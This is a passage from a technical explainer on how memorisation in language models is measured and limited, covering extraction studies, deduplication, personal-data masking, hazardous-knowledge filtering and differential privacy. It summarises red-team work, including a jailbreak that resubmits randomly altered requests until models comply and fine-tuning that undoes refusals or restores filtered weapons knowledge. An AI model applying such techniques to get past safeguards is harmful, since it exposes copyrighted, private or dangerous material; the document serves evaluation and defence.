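They can find out by planting a canary, a made-up string that exists nowhere else, in the training data. Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure for this in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). Suppose the canary is a random nine-digit number. After training, the tester ranks all billion possible numbers by the probability the model gives them and calculates the canary's exposure:

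$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible strings}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the canary})$$

If the model has learned nothing about the canary, its rank will be random, typically somewhere in the middle of the list, and its exposure will be about 1. If the canary comes first, its exposure will be about 30. A developer can plant different canaries once, ten times and a hundred times to see how many repetitions make a secret recoverable. Ranking a billion strings takes a lot of computation, so testers estimate the rank from a sample.

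Only someone who controls the training data can plant canaries, and they have to do it before training starts. Models also memorise a random number differently from a real address surrounded by ordinary sentences. Johnny Wei and colleagues addressed this second problem in *Hubble* (2025) by training pairs of open models, one on normal data and the other on the same data with added book passages, biographies and test questions. The normal model shows what a model would produce without having seen the additions. They found that memorisation depended on how often a secret appeared relative to the size of the training set, so models remembered a password that appeared once better when the training set was small. Models could also forget secrets that appeared only early in training.

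In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues (2025) found that a model could start to output personal details it had seen earlier in training and seemingly forgotten, after it trained on similar-looking details of other people. Adding some people's data increased the memorisation of other people's by up to about 7.5 times in the experiments. Removing one person's data could also cause the model to memorise someone else's. A developer that deletes one person's records on request and retrains the model therefore has to repeat the test for everybody, because a clean result from the previous model may no longer hold.

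### Why membership inference is weaker evidence

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data, without trying to get the model to reproduce it. The simplest version checks whether the record is unusually predictable to the model. But a press release full of stock phrases is predictable whether or not the model was trained on it. Comparisons between old and new documents have a similar flaw, because a test that seems to detect training data may only be detecting the topics and vocabulary of earlier years.

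Stronger tests involve training many reference models, some with a given record and some without it, and checking which group the target model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) applied this method to models of up to a billion parameters. Under realistic training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record from outside the training data, so random guessing would score 0.5.

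A score of 0.7 can reveal a difference between two large groups of documents, but it is poor evidence of whether one person's medical record or one author's book was in the training data. Today's leading models are also far larger than those in the experiment, and an outsider cannot train hundreds of reference copies of them. The developer doesn't need the test, since it can search its own training data.

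Extraction is much better evidence of membership. If a model outputs a long, distinctive passage that was not in its prompt, that passage was almost certainly in its training data, although the model may have learned it from quotations on the web rather than from the full book. A failed extraction proves little, because most training text leaves too weak a trace to recover.

### How much of a book comes out

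A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) applied the probabilistic test to whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved along each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at each position and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* well enough to reproduce the next 50 tokens more than half the time. For an earlier Llama model of similar size, the figure was 4.4 per cent.

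Most books had far lower figures. Llama 3.1 70B's figure was 0.13 per cent for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. So an average over a library would hide the few books that a model has stored almost completely, and the result for a famous book is a poor guide to the result for a typical one.

Because they had the weights, Cooper and colleagues could also search systematically for the most likely long continuation. They recovered nearly the entire Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short opening passage.

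Users of hosted models cannot run that search, and they also have to get past refusals and filters. Ahmed and colleagues tested four such models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and, if it continued the text correctly, repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team used a jailbreak that resubmits randomly altered versions of a request until the model complies. For the Harry Potter novel, the jailbreak took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1.

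A program measured the result by finding runs of words that appeared in both the output and the book, then joining runs separated by only a few differing words. It discarded joined passages with fewer than 100 matching words and divided the number of matching words that remained by the length of the book. This measure, called near-verbatim recall, excludes short coincidental matches. It also misses passages that the model reproduced in the wrong order, so it is more likely to understate copying than overstate it.

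Recall of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 95.8 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent for Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude also output almost the whole text of another copyrighted book and of two books in the public domain. But most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less, even though the team had chosen mainly books that Llama was known to have memorised heavily.

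These figures cannot be used to rank the four models, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each one to recover the most text, and mainly reported the best run. GPT-4.1's 4.0 per cent also reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter. The rest of the book may be in its weights, but the test ended too early to show whether it is. The team waited 90 days before publishing so that the companies could respond, and the method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. All four models have since had successors, which would need separate tests.

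### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

If refusals can hide memorised text, a tester may learn more by weakening them. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 answers per passage. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4 per cent on average, and its longest run in one answer was 26 words.

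The effect did not depend on whose books were used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, and fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well. This suggests that the models stored the text during pretraining and that fine-tuning made it easier to extract.

The headline percentages are disputed, however, because of how the team counted. Their measure, bmc@5, marks every word in the book that is part of a run of at least five words matching any of the model's answers. It removes parts that share a five-word run with the prompt, pools the matches from all the answers and reports the share of the book's words that are marked.

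A five-word run is much shorter than the roughly 38 words used in the standard test, and a phrase such as "at the end of the" occurs in many books. Pooling 100 answers also makes accidental matches more likely. If each answer had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of covering a given word by accident, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 answers covered it.

The paper's own results show how little the coverage figure reveals about copying. The following figures are for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami:

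| Book | Coverage by runs of five or more words | Longest run in one answer | Separate runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 92% | 394 words | 249 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 69% | 444 words | 1,256 |
| *American Gods* | 49% | 181 words | 90 |
| *The Client* | 47% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 43% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Beach Read* | 38% | 17 words | 0 |

*American Gods* and *The Client* have almost the same coverage, but only the first has any long runs. The last two columns compare each answer only with the passage it was meant to reproduce, so they may miss longer runs from elsewhere in the book. Even so, 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model have coverage of 20 to 51 per cent but no run of more than 20 words.

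The prompts could also produce matches, because each summary was about half as long as the passage and kept its characters and the order of events. Suppose a novel contains the words "Ruth and her brother walked back to the harbour", and the summary says that Ruth returns on foot to the harbour with her brother. From that summary, a model could write the original nine words without having seen the book. The trimming step would not remove them, because the summary shares no five-word run with the sentence.

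Liu and colleagues address this concern with a statistical check. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the overlap between summary and passage had almost no correlation with the longest run of words that the model copied from the book. This is good evidence that leakage did not produce the long runs, but it does not show where the five-word runs came from, because the check measured only the longest match for each passage, not coverage.

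The paper has no negative control, which a tester needs to separate memorisation from coincidence and leakage. A tester could repeat the whole procedure on books published after the model's training, which the model cannot have memorised, using the same kind of summaries, the same fine-tuning and the same 100 answers. The coverage measured on those books would be the level to expect without memorisation.

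Liu and colleagues estimated chance overlap by comparing books with answers that the models had written for unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.1 per cent. The averages after fine-tuning were 35.2 per cent for books by the same author and 48.5 per cent for books by others, so chance overlap explains only part of the result. But the models wrote the unrelated answers from summaries of other books, which could not supply names and events from the book being compared. Coverage without memorisation is therefore probably higher than 11 per cent, but nobody has measured how much higher.

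Another experiment suggests the same. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real novels, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* roughly tripled, from 6.3 to 19.4 per cent, but its longest copied run in one answer stayed at 18 words.

The coverage figures also weaken the paper's finding that the three models had memorised nearly the same parts of each book. All three received the same summaries, so some of the overlap could come from the prompts.

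None of this accounts for the long runs, because a model does not produce 444 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones* by rearranging a summary. About 40 per cent of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words also came from passages of the book that the prompt had not described. The experiment is strong evidence that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text that refusals had blocked, but it doesn't reliably measure how much of a book a model has stored.

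Liu and colleagues suggest that users could extract large parts of books with little effort and read them instead of paying, and *On Memorization* (2026), a post by Authors Alliance, an American non-profit for authors, quotes that argument. But anyone repeating the experiment would need the book, both to write the summaries and to pick the matching fragments out of the answers and put them in order. At OpenAI's list prices, generating the answers from GPT-4o alone would cost roughly $14,400 for the 81 books, or about $180 per book. Accidental copying is a more realistic worry, because a writer who fine-tunes a model to imitate an author's style could publish a long passage from one of that author's books without recognising it.

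### A checklist for a sound test

Someone commissioning a memorisation test, or reading the results of one, can check whether the testers did the following:

1. They stated whether they knew the text was in the training data. If they only suspected it, the matches need to be long and distinctive enough to rule out other explanations.
2. They set the shortest match that counts before seeing the results, and reported how long the matches were as well as their total. About 50 tokens is usual for exact matches, and Ahmed and colleagues required 100 words for near-exact ones. For a phone number or a password, they compared the real string with random alternatives.
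3. They gave the number of tries and the sampling settings. "The model reproduced this page" means one thing after a single request and another after 10,000.
4. They kept the wording and details of the target out of the prompt as far as possible, and published the prompts so that others could look for leaks.
5. They ran the same procedure, from the first prompt to the final count, on comparable text that the model could not have seen.
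6. They said whether they had tested the model alone or the whole product with its refusals and filters. A developer should do both, because a filter can stop a passage from reaching users while leaving it in the weights.
7. They chose the books or records before testing and reported all of them, including the failures, along with the cost. A best result shows that extraction is possible, and only the full set shows how common it is.
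8. They repeated the test after any further training, including fine-tuning by customers.

An outside tester can rarely meet all eight conditions for a hosted model, because the developer controls the training data, the weights and the filters. The developer can meet them, and can also plant canaries before training.

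## Choosing and cleaning the training data

Removing repeated text is a sensible first step in cleaning training data, because repetition makes models more likely to memorise it and because removing copies leaves less text for later checks to process.

### Removing repeated text

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found the same 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. The researchers built two tools for removing such repeats, and developers still use the same methods.

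The first tool finds exact repeats. It joins all the documents into one long string and lists every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Two copies of a passage start with the same words, so they end up next to each other in the list, and the tool only has to compare neighbours. It deletes repeated runs of 50 tokens or more.

The second tool finds near-duplicates, such as two pages of a travel site that differ only in the city and the dates. It treats each document as a set of five-token sequences and measures the overlap $s$ between two documents, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Checking every pair among 360 million documents would take far too long, so the program computes a short numerical signature for each document and compares only pairs whose signatures partly match. The chance that it picks out a given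 pair is

$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$$

The tool catches 99.5 per cent of copies with an overlap of 0.8, but only 30 per cent at 0.7 and 0.04 per cent at 0.5, so it misses nearly all loose copies.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of removing duplicates by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and the cleaned data, then generating 100,000 texts from each without a prompt. With the original data, 1.9 per cent of the output tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. Removing near-duplicates cut this to 0.19 per cent, and removing exact repeats cut it to 0.14 per cent. The models trained on cleaned data predicted new text about as well or better, and training took less computation because the datasets were up to 19 per cent smaller.

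Deduplication helps less when someone prompts the model with the start of a passage. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues did this with passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, and found that exact deduplication reduced the share memorised from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. They suspected that some copies had survived, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes takes shortcuts. For example, *GneissWeb* (2025), a recipe for preparing web text, splits the data into parts and removes exact repeats only within each part, so a passage that occurs once in each of 20 parts stays in the data 20 times.

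Even when both tools work perfectly, they leave short quotations in the data. A 30-word line from a novel may appear in thousands of reviews and school essays, but the first tool misses it because it falls below the 50-token limit, and the second misses it because the surrounding text differs too much. A developer could lower the limit, but that would also cut stock phrases out of the middle of ordinary documents. Lee and colleagues also warn that deduplication may remove an author's name and leave the work, because credits often repeat across documents.

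Reworded copies are a bigger problem. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a small model on books into which they had inserted made-up 100-token passages, ten copies of each. They then measured how well a membership inference test could recognise the passages, where guessing scores 0.5. A single copy scored 0.59 and ten exact copies scored 0.90. When the copies each differed from the original in four tokens, the score was still 0.87, which is about 90 per cent of the increase produced by exact repetition. Four changes spread evenly through a passage are enough to get it past a 50-token filter.

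Such copies are common. In the Pile, a large public training set, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30 per cent of repeated passages had at least one variant with no more than four tokens changed. The later, published version of the research put the effect somewhat lower. Copies with a tenth of their text changed keep 60 to 80 per cent of the effect of exact ones, according to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026). *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that as models become more capable, two documents with the same meaning but different wording affect training in increasingly similar ways. That study concerned wasted training rather than extraction, but it suggests that a rule for duplicates that suits a small model may be too lax for a large one.

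Deduplication does not help with a password or medical record that occurs only once. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting such data in a larger training set and placing it early enough in training for the model to forget it. Removing it is safer, because Borkar and colleagues found that seemingly forgotten details can return.

### Finding and masking personal data

Masking replaces personal details in the training text with a neutral placeholder. The detectors that need the least computation use pattern rules, such as that an email address has an @ sign followed by a domain name. These rules can scan an entire training set, but they work well only where the format is distinctive. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) ran a set of them on the Pile and checked a sample of the matches by hand. It estimated that 12.6 million of the 16.4 million apparent email addresses were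 real, but only about 278,000 of the 1.28 million apparent phone numbers were. The check covered only matches, so it could not measure how many real items the rules had missed.

A detector therefore needs two scores. Recall is the share of real items that it finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. Trained detectors are meant to improve both scores by using the surrounding words, and Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines such detectors with pattern rules. On medical and legal texts in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio found every email address without a false alarm. Its precision and recall for locations were between 52 and 62 per cent. It found all the dates, but only 13 per cent of what it masked as a date or time should have been masked.

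Results also vary widely between products. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on 1,773 scanned documents and found that Presidio caught 97 per cent of the documents with American Social Security numbers, Google's detector 93 per cent, Amazon's 77 per cent and Microsoft's commercial one 70 per cent. None of the four could detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive information the auditors had recorded, or tell a home address from an employer's. The auditors eventually marked the documents by hand, which is not feasible for a training set of a trillion words.

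Language models are better at detecting personal data in hard cases. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 records in 25 languages. The rule-based detector found 7 per cent of the most sensitive items, while the large language models did better on these than on less sensitive ones. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested detectors on transcripts of maths lessons, where most numbers are harmless. Several language models matched Presidio's recall of up to 78 per cent with far fewer false alarms. About three-quarters of Presidio's flags were wrong.

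However, running a large model over a whole training set costs too much. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) instead trains a small detector on existing examples that GPT-5 Mini relabelled according to written definitions. At a low rate of false alarms, this detector found more personal information than larger ones did.

Even a good detector misses many personal details in a large training set. If the set contains a million personal details and the detector has a recall of 95 per cent, it misses 50,000 of them. If its precision is 25 per cent, it also masks 2.85 million harmless items while catching the other 950,000. Repeated details are harder to remove completely. If one person's phone number is on 100 pages and the detector has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing it on each, the chance that at least one copy survives is 99.4 per cent. In practice, the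 misses cluster in unusual formats and less common languages, so some people get much less protection than average.

Masking also cannot deal with facts that identify someone only in combination. Someone might mention in a forum post that they are a vet, live in a village of 900 people and had twins in March. No detector for names or numbers would flag any of this, but a neighbour would know who wrote it. The facts may also be spread over several documents that each look harmless. While preparing their experiments, Wei and colleagues found that small models trained on chat histories leaked the personalities attached to random usernames. To prevent this, a developer has to leave out the whole source or limit what the model can learn from any one person's text.

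### Licensed text and opt-outs

Training only on text that is in the public domain or under an open licence excludes most protected works. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is the largest test of whether this can produce a useful model. It presents an eight-terabyte collection of such text and compares small models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on several datasets. The model trained on its selection of open text averaged 40.8 on standard tests, against 39.6 for one trained on the Pile, which contains unlicensed material, and 37.6 for one trained on Common Corpus, an earlier open collection.

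The team also trained two larger models, called Comma, on one and two trillion tokens, and reported that they did better than models trained on equal amounts of unlicensed text. The second scored 49.8 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent. So open text is not noticeably worse per token, but there is much less of it. Meta trained its Llama 4 models on up to 40 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as the second Comma model.

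A licence also covers only what the person granting it owns. Someone who pastes someone else's song lyric into an openly licensed wiki cannot license the lyric, and a programmer who copies another person's file into a free software project cannot change that file's terms. A developer that checks only the stated licence will accept both. To catch them, it would have to compare the collection with the protected works, which it may not have. Many open licences also require credit to the author, but a model may reproduce a memorised passage without giving it.

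Under an opt-out system, the developer uses whatever it can reach unless the owner objects, usually by posting a notice against automated collection on a website. The notice covers only that site, so a newspaper can block collectors from its own pages but not from a blog that has copied the article. An objection made after training does not change the model's weights. Owners also struggle to find out whether a developer respected their wishes. One proposal is the copyright trap, a unique made-up passage that the owner hides in a web page and later tests for in new models. The original version needed up to 1,000 identical copies, which deduplication would remove, so Shilov and colleagues varied the copies slightly.

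### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Finding dangerous knowledge requires more judgement than finding duplicates, because most text about viruses is harmless or useful. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of such filtering. It used two stages to reduce computation. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on dual-use biology, and a simple program searched the training data for them. More than 91 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scored the rest, and those above a set threshold were removed. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into training the model.

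The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter used no classifier and dropped every document with at least two listed terms, about 8 per cent of the total. The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology that is not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects were no worse.

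O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the dual-use documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Defences added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best of these. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the other defences but had no effect on the filtered models.

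Data filtering is still cheap to reverse for someone who has the right data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that the main obstacle is getting the data, since the WMDP tests and documents cost over $200,000 to make. The strength of that protection depends on the field. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, and found that restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. An attacker needs no experts to write the data for these models, because collections of protein sequences are public.

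Filtering stops working when the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, prevented this. However, no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. This weakness matters less when the text is easy to find, since an attacker could read it without the model, and more when the model can search the web and connect scattered findings.

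Anthropic's own experiment had a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported that filtering lowered a model's score on a test of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. This is a 33 per cent reduction when measured above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

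The experiment's most accurate classifier, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost too much to run on every document, so the team used it only to recheck those that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly *higher* on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The team had measured the classifiers' accuracy on documents written by an AI model, which probably differed too much from real web pages. A filter's score on labelled examples is therefore weak evidence that it works, and a developer has to train a model on the filtered data to find out.

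### Newer methods

Dropping whole documents loses a lot of useful text and misses dangerous sentences in harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to have dangerous abilities. After token filtering, that model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both methods worked better on larger models. The token-filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, and did so twice as often as an unfiltered model after the same training. The document-filtered model learned this badly and refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

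Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical documents, but they kept some of them and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting them. With filtering alone, a billion-parameter model needed to train on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered one. With the extra steps it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. That is still only around 1.6 million words, an amount anyone can download.

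These figures are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did, and some of that ability is probably familiarity with vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts. Readers therefore need to know how a study tested recovery to interpret a claim that filtering resists fine-tuning.

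Filtering also removes knowledge that trusted users such as vaccine researchers need, and training a second model for them is very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave one model a removable module for each sensitive field. The virology module, for example, always learns from virology text, while the rest of the network learns from it only part of the time. In models of up to five billion parameters, deleting the module after training worked about as well as filtering, and one training run replaced five. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general science for any method to separate.

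### Deciding what to leave out

Cleaning takes little computing compared with training, so its main drawback is lost knowledge. In the final stage of training in *Deep Ignorance*, the word list alone would have removed 9.4 per cent of documents, but the classifier rejected only 5.0 per cent. Nearly half of what the word list would have removed was therefore classified as harmless. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training benefit even from data that ordinary quality filters would reject. A developer should therefore be able to name the harm that each filter prevents.

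Removing too little data is harder to fix than removing too much. If a filter removes too much, the developer can add the material in later training or let trusted users' models look it up, although *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites evidence that models may not learn knowledge as well when it is added after pretraining. If a filter removes too little, the developer has to repeat weeks or months of pretraining or rely on unlearning, which a little fine-tuning can often reverse. This favours strict filters for weapons knowledge and private records, and looser ones for text that is merely low-quality.

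Before the main training run, a developer can test each filter by training two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and comparing what they know about the unwanted subject and about neighbouring subjects such as ordinary biology. Outsiders rarely see such results. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, noted that some developers reported filtering for safety but none had published their method, how much data they removed or what difference it made.

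## Training methods that limit memorisation

Cleaning a large training set always leaves some private details and copyrighted passages in it, so developers can also change the training procedure to make the weights store less of any single record. Differential privacy does this with a mathematical guarantee, but it makes the model noticeably worse. Other methods have smaller drawbacks and can work well against long copied passages, but they come without a guarantee.

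### What differential privacy guarantees

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It limits how much any one training record can change what the trained model does. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

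The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A "result" here is a complete trained model, and the probabilities come from randomness in training. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. When ε is 0, the extra record has no effect, and when ε is 2, any result is at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely with the record as without it. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance for cases that break this limit.

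Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain hospital letter was in the training data, and then examines the model. With an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, what they find can multiply the odds by at most 7.4. The odds can therefore rise from 1 to 1 to at most 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 88 per cent. If they had started at 1 per cent, the probability could rise only to about 7 per cent.

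The 88 per cent limit concerns only whether the letter was in the training data. The letter's contents are much better protected. If a model trained without the letter had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the nine-digit patient number in it, a model trained with the letter would have a chance of at most 7.4 in a billion, plus delta. Both limits hold whatever anyone later does with the model, including fine-tuning it, which is a large advantage over refusals.

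### Private training step by step

In ordinary training, the program takes a batch of examples and computes their average gradient, a list of the small changes to the weights that would improve its predictions. It then changes the weights accordingly. The standard private version, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, works as follows:

1. The program draws each batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
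2. It computes a separate gradient for each example.
3. It clips each gradient, which means scaling it down if its length exceeds a fixed limit $C$. A rare password may produce a very large gradient because the model predicts it so badly, and clipping stops it from having more influence than any other example is allowed.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and divides by the batch size.
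5. It updates the weights and adds the privacy loss from this step to a running total.

For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, the third and fourth steps give

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

The running total is called the privacy budget. Adding up the epsilons of all the steps would exhaust it quickly, since 100,000 steps at 0.01 each come to 1,000, which is too high to give a useful guarantee. Modern accounting methods get far lower totals by tracking the probability distribution of the privacy loss. They also account for the random choice of batches, because a record loses no privacy in a step when it is not in the batch, and outsiders don't know which batches it was in. In practice, developers choose the final epsilon and the number of steps in advance, then calculate how much noise they need.

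The noise makes learning slower and less stable. Developers can compensate with larger batches, because the program adds the noise once per batch and then divides it by the batch size. The same noise is 500 times smaller in the average of a batch of 500,000 than in that of a batch of 1,000. Larger batches require a great deal of computing and include each record more often, which uses up some of the privacy budget, but the reduction in noise is usually worth the extra budget used.

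### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma has one billion parameters and was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start when it came out in September 2025. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model's epsilon is at most 2 and its delta at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google reused the 13 trillion tokens of training text from an earlier model, Gemma 2, and split them into sequences of 1,024 tokens.

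Training VaultGemma took 100,000 updates with batches of about 518,000 sequences. For each update, 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time over 64 rounds. Counting repeats, the model trained on about 53 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for its much larger Llama 4 models. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. They found that raising epsilon to loosen the privacy guarantee brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computing power or data.

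The table compares VaultGemma's scores on three benchmarks with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
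|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. However, private training would be expected to cause VaultGemma's much lower score on TriviaQA, since a model that cannot learn much from any single sequence will struggle with facts that appear in only a few.

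Google ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages and found no exact matches and no near matches (those differing by at most 10 per cent). By the rule of three, this puts the memorisation rate below about three in a million for passages chosen in the same way. All the ordinary Gemma models had memorised a detectable share of their training data.

Developers usually set delta well below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published each record outright with probability delta would still satisfy the definition of differential privacy. VaultGemma's delta is about one in nine billion, which is larger than one divided by its roughly 12.7 billion training sequences. This weakens the formal guarantee but does not suggest that a leak is likely, because adding noise during training does not expose whole records in this all-or-nothing way.

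No larger open model of this kind seems to have appeared by September 2026, when *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. Many developers instead take an ordinary pretrained model and apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune it on sensitive data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for a code-completion model. Private fine-tuning needs far less computing than private pretraining, and Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes free software for it. But private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Google's report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details in pretraining.

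### What counts as one record

The definition protects one record, so the protection depends on what the developer counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words. Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short documents together. Sinha and McKenna say that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

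The guarantee weakens quickly as the same text appears in more sequences, because their epsilons add up. If the hospital letter is in two sequences, the effective epsilon is 4 and a 50 per cent suspicion can rise to 98 per cent. The upper limit on the probability that the model produces the patient number rises from 7.4 in a billion for one sequence to about one in 800 for seven. For eleven sequences the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so it no longer rules anything out. These are worst cases, and actual leakage is likely to be much lower.

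Google's own sampling could create such repeats. Google included some documents up to seven times to give better sources more weight, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. The guarantee counts each copy as a separate record.

A developer with data from known users, such as a keyboard app, can count everything from one person as a single record. Sinha and McKenna say this would be better where possible. It is not possible with web text, because nobody has a reliable list of which pages mention which people. Even a privacy guarantee for each author would not cover what other people write about someone.

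### Leaving tokens out of the loss

A much cheaper approach is to stop the model from learning complete passages. During training, the program computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of this calculation. For a text of $L$ tokens, their "goldfish loss" is

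$$-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

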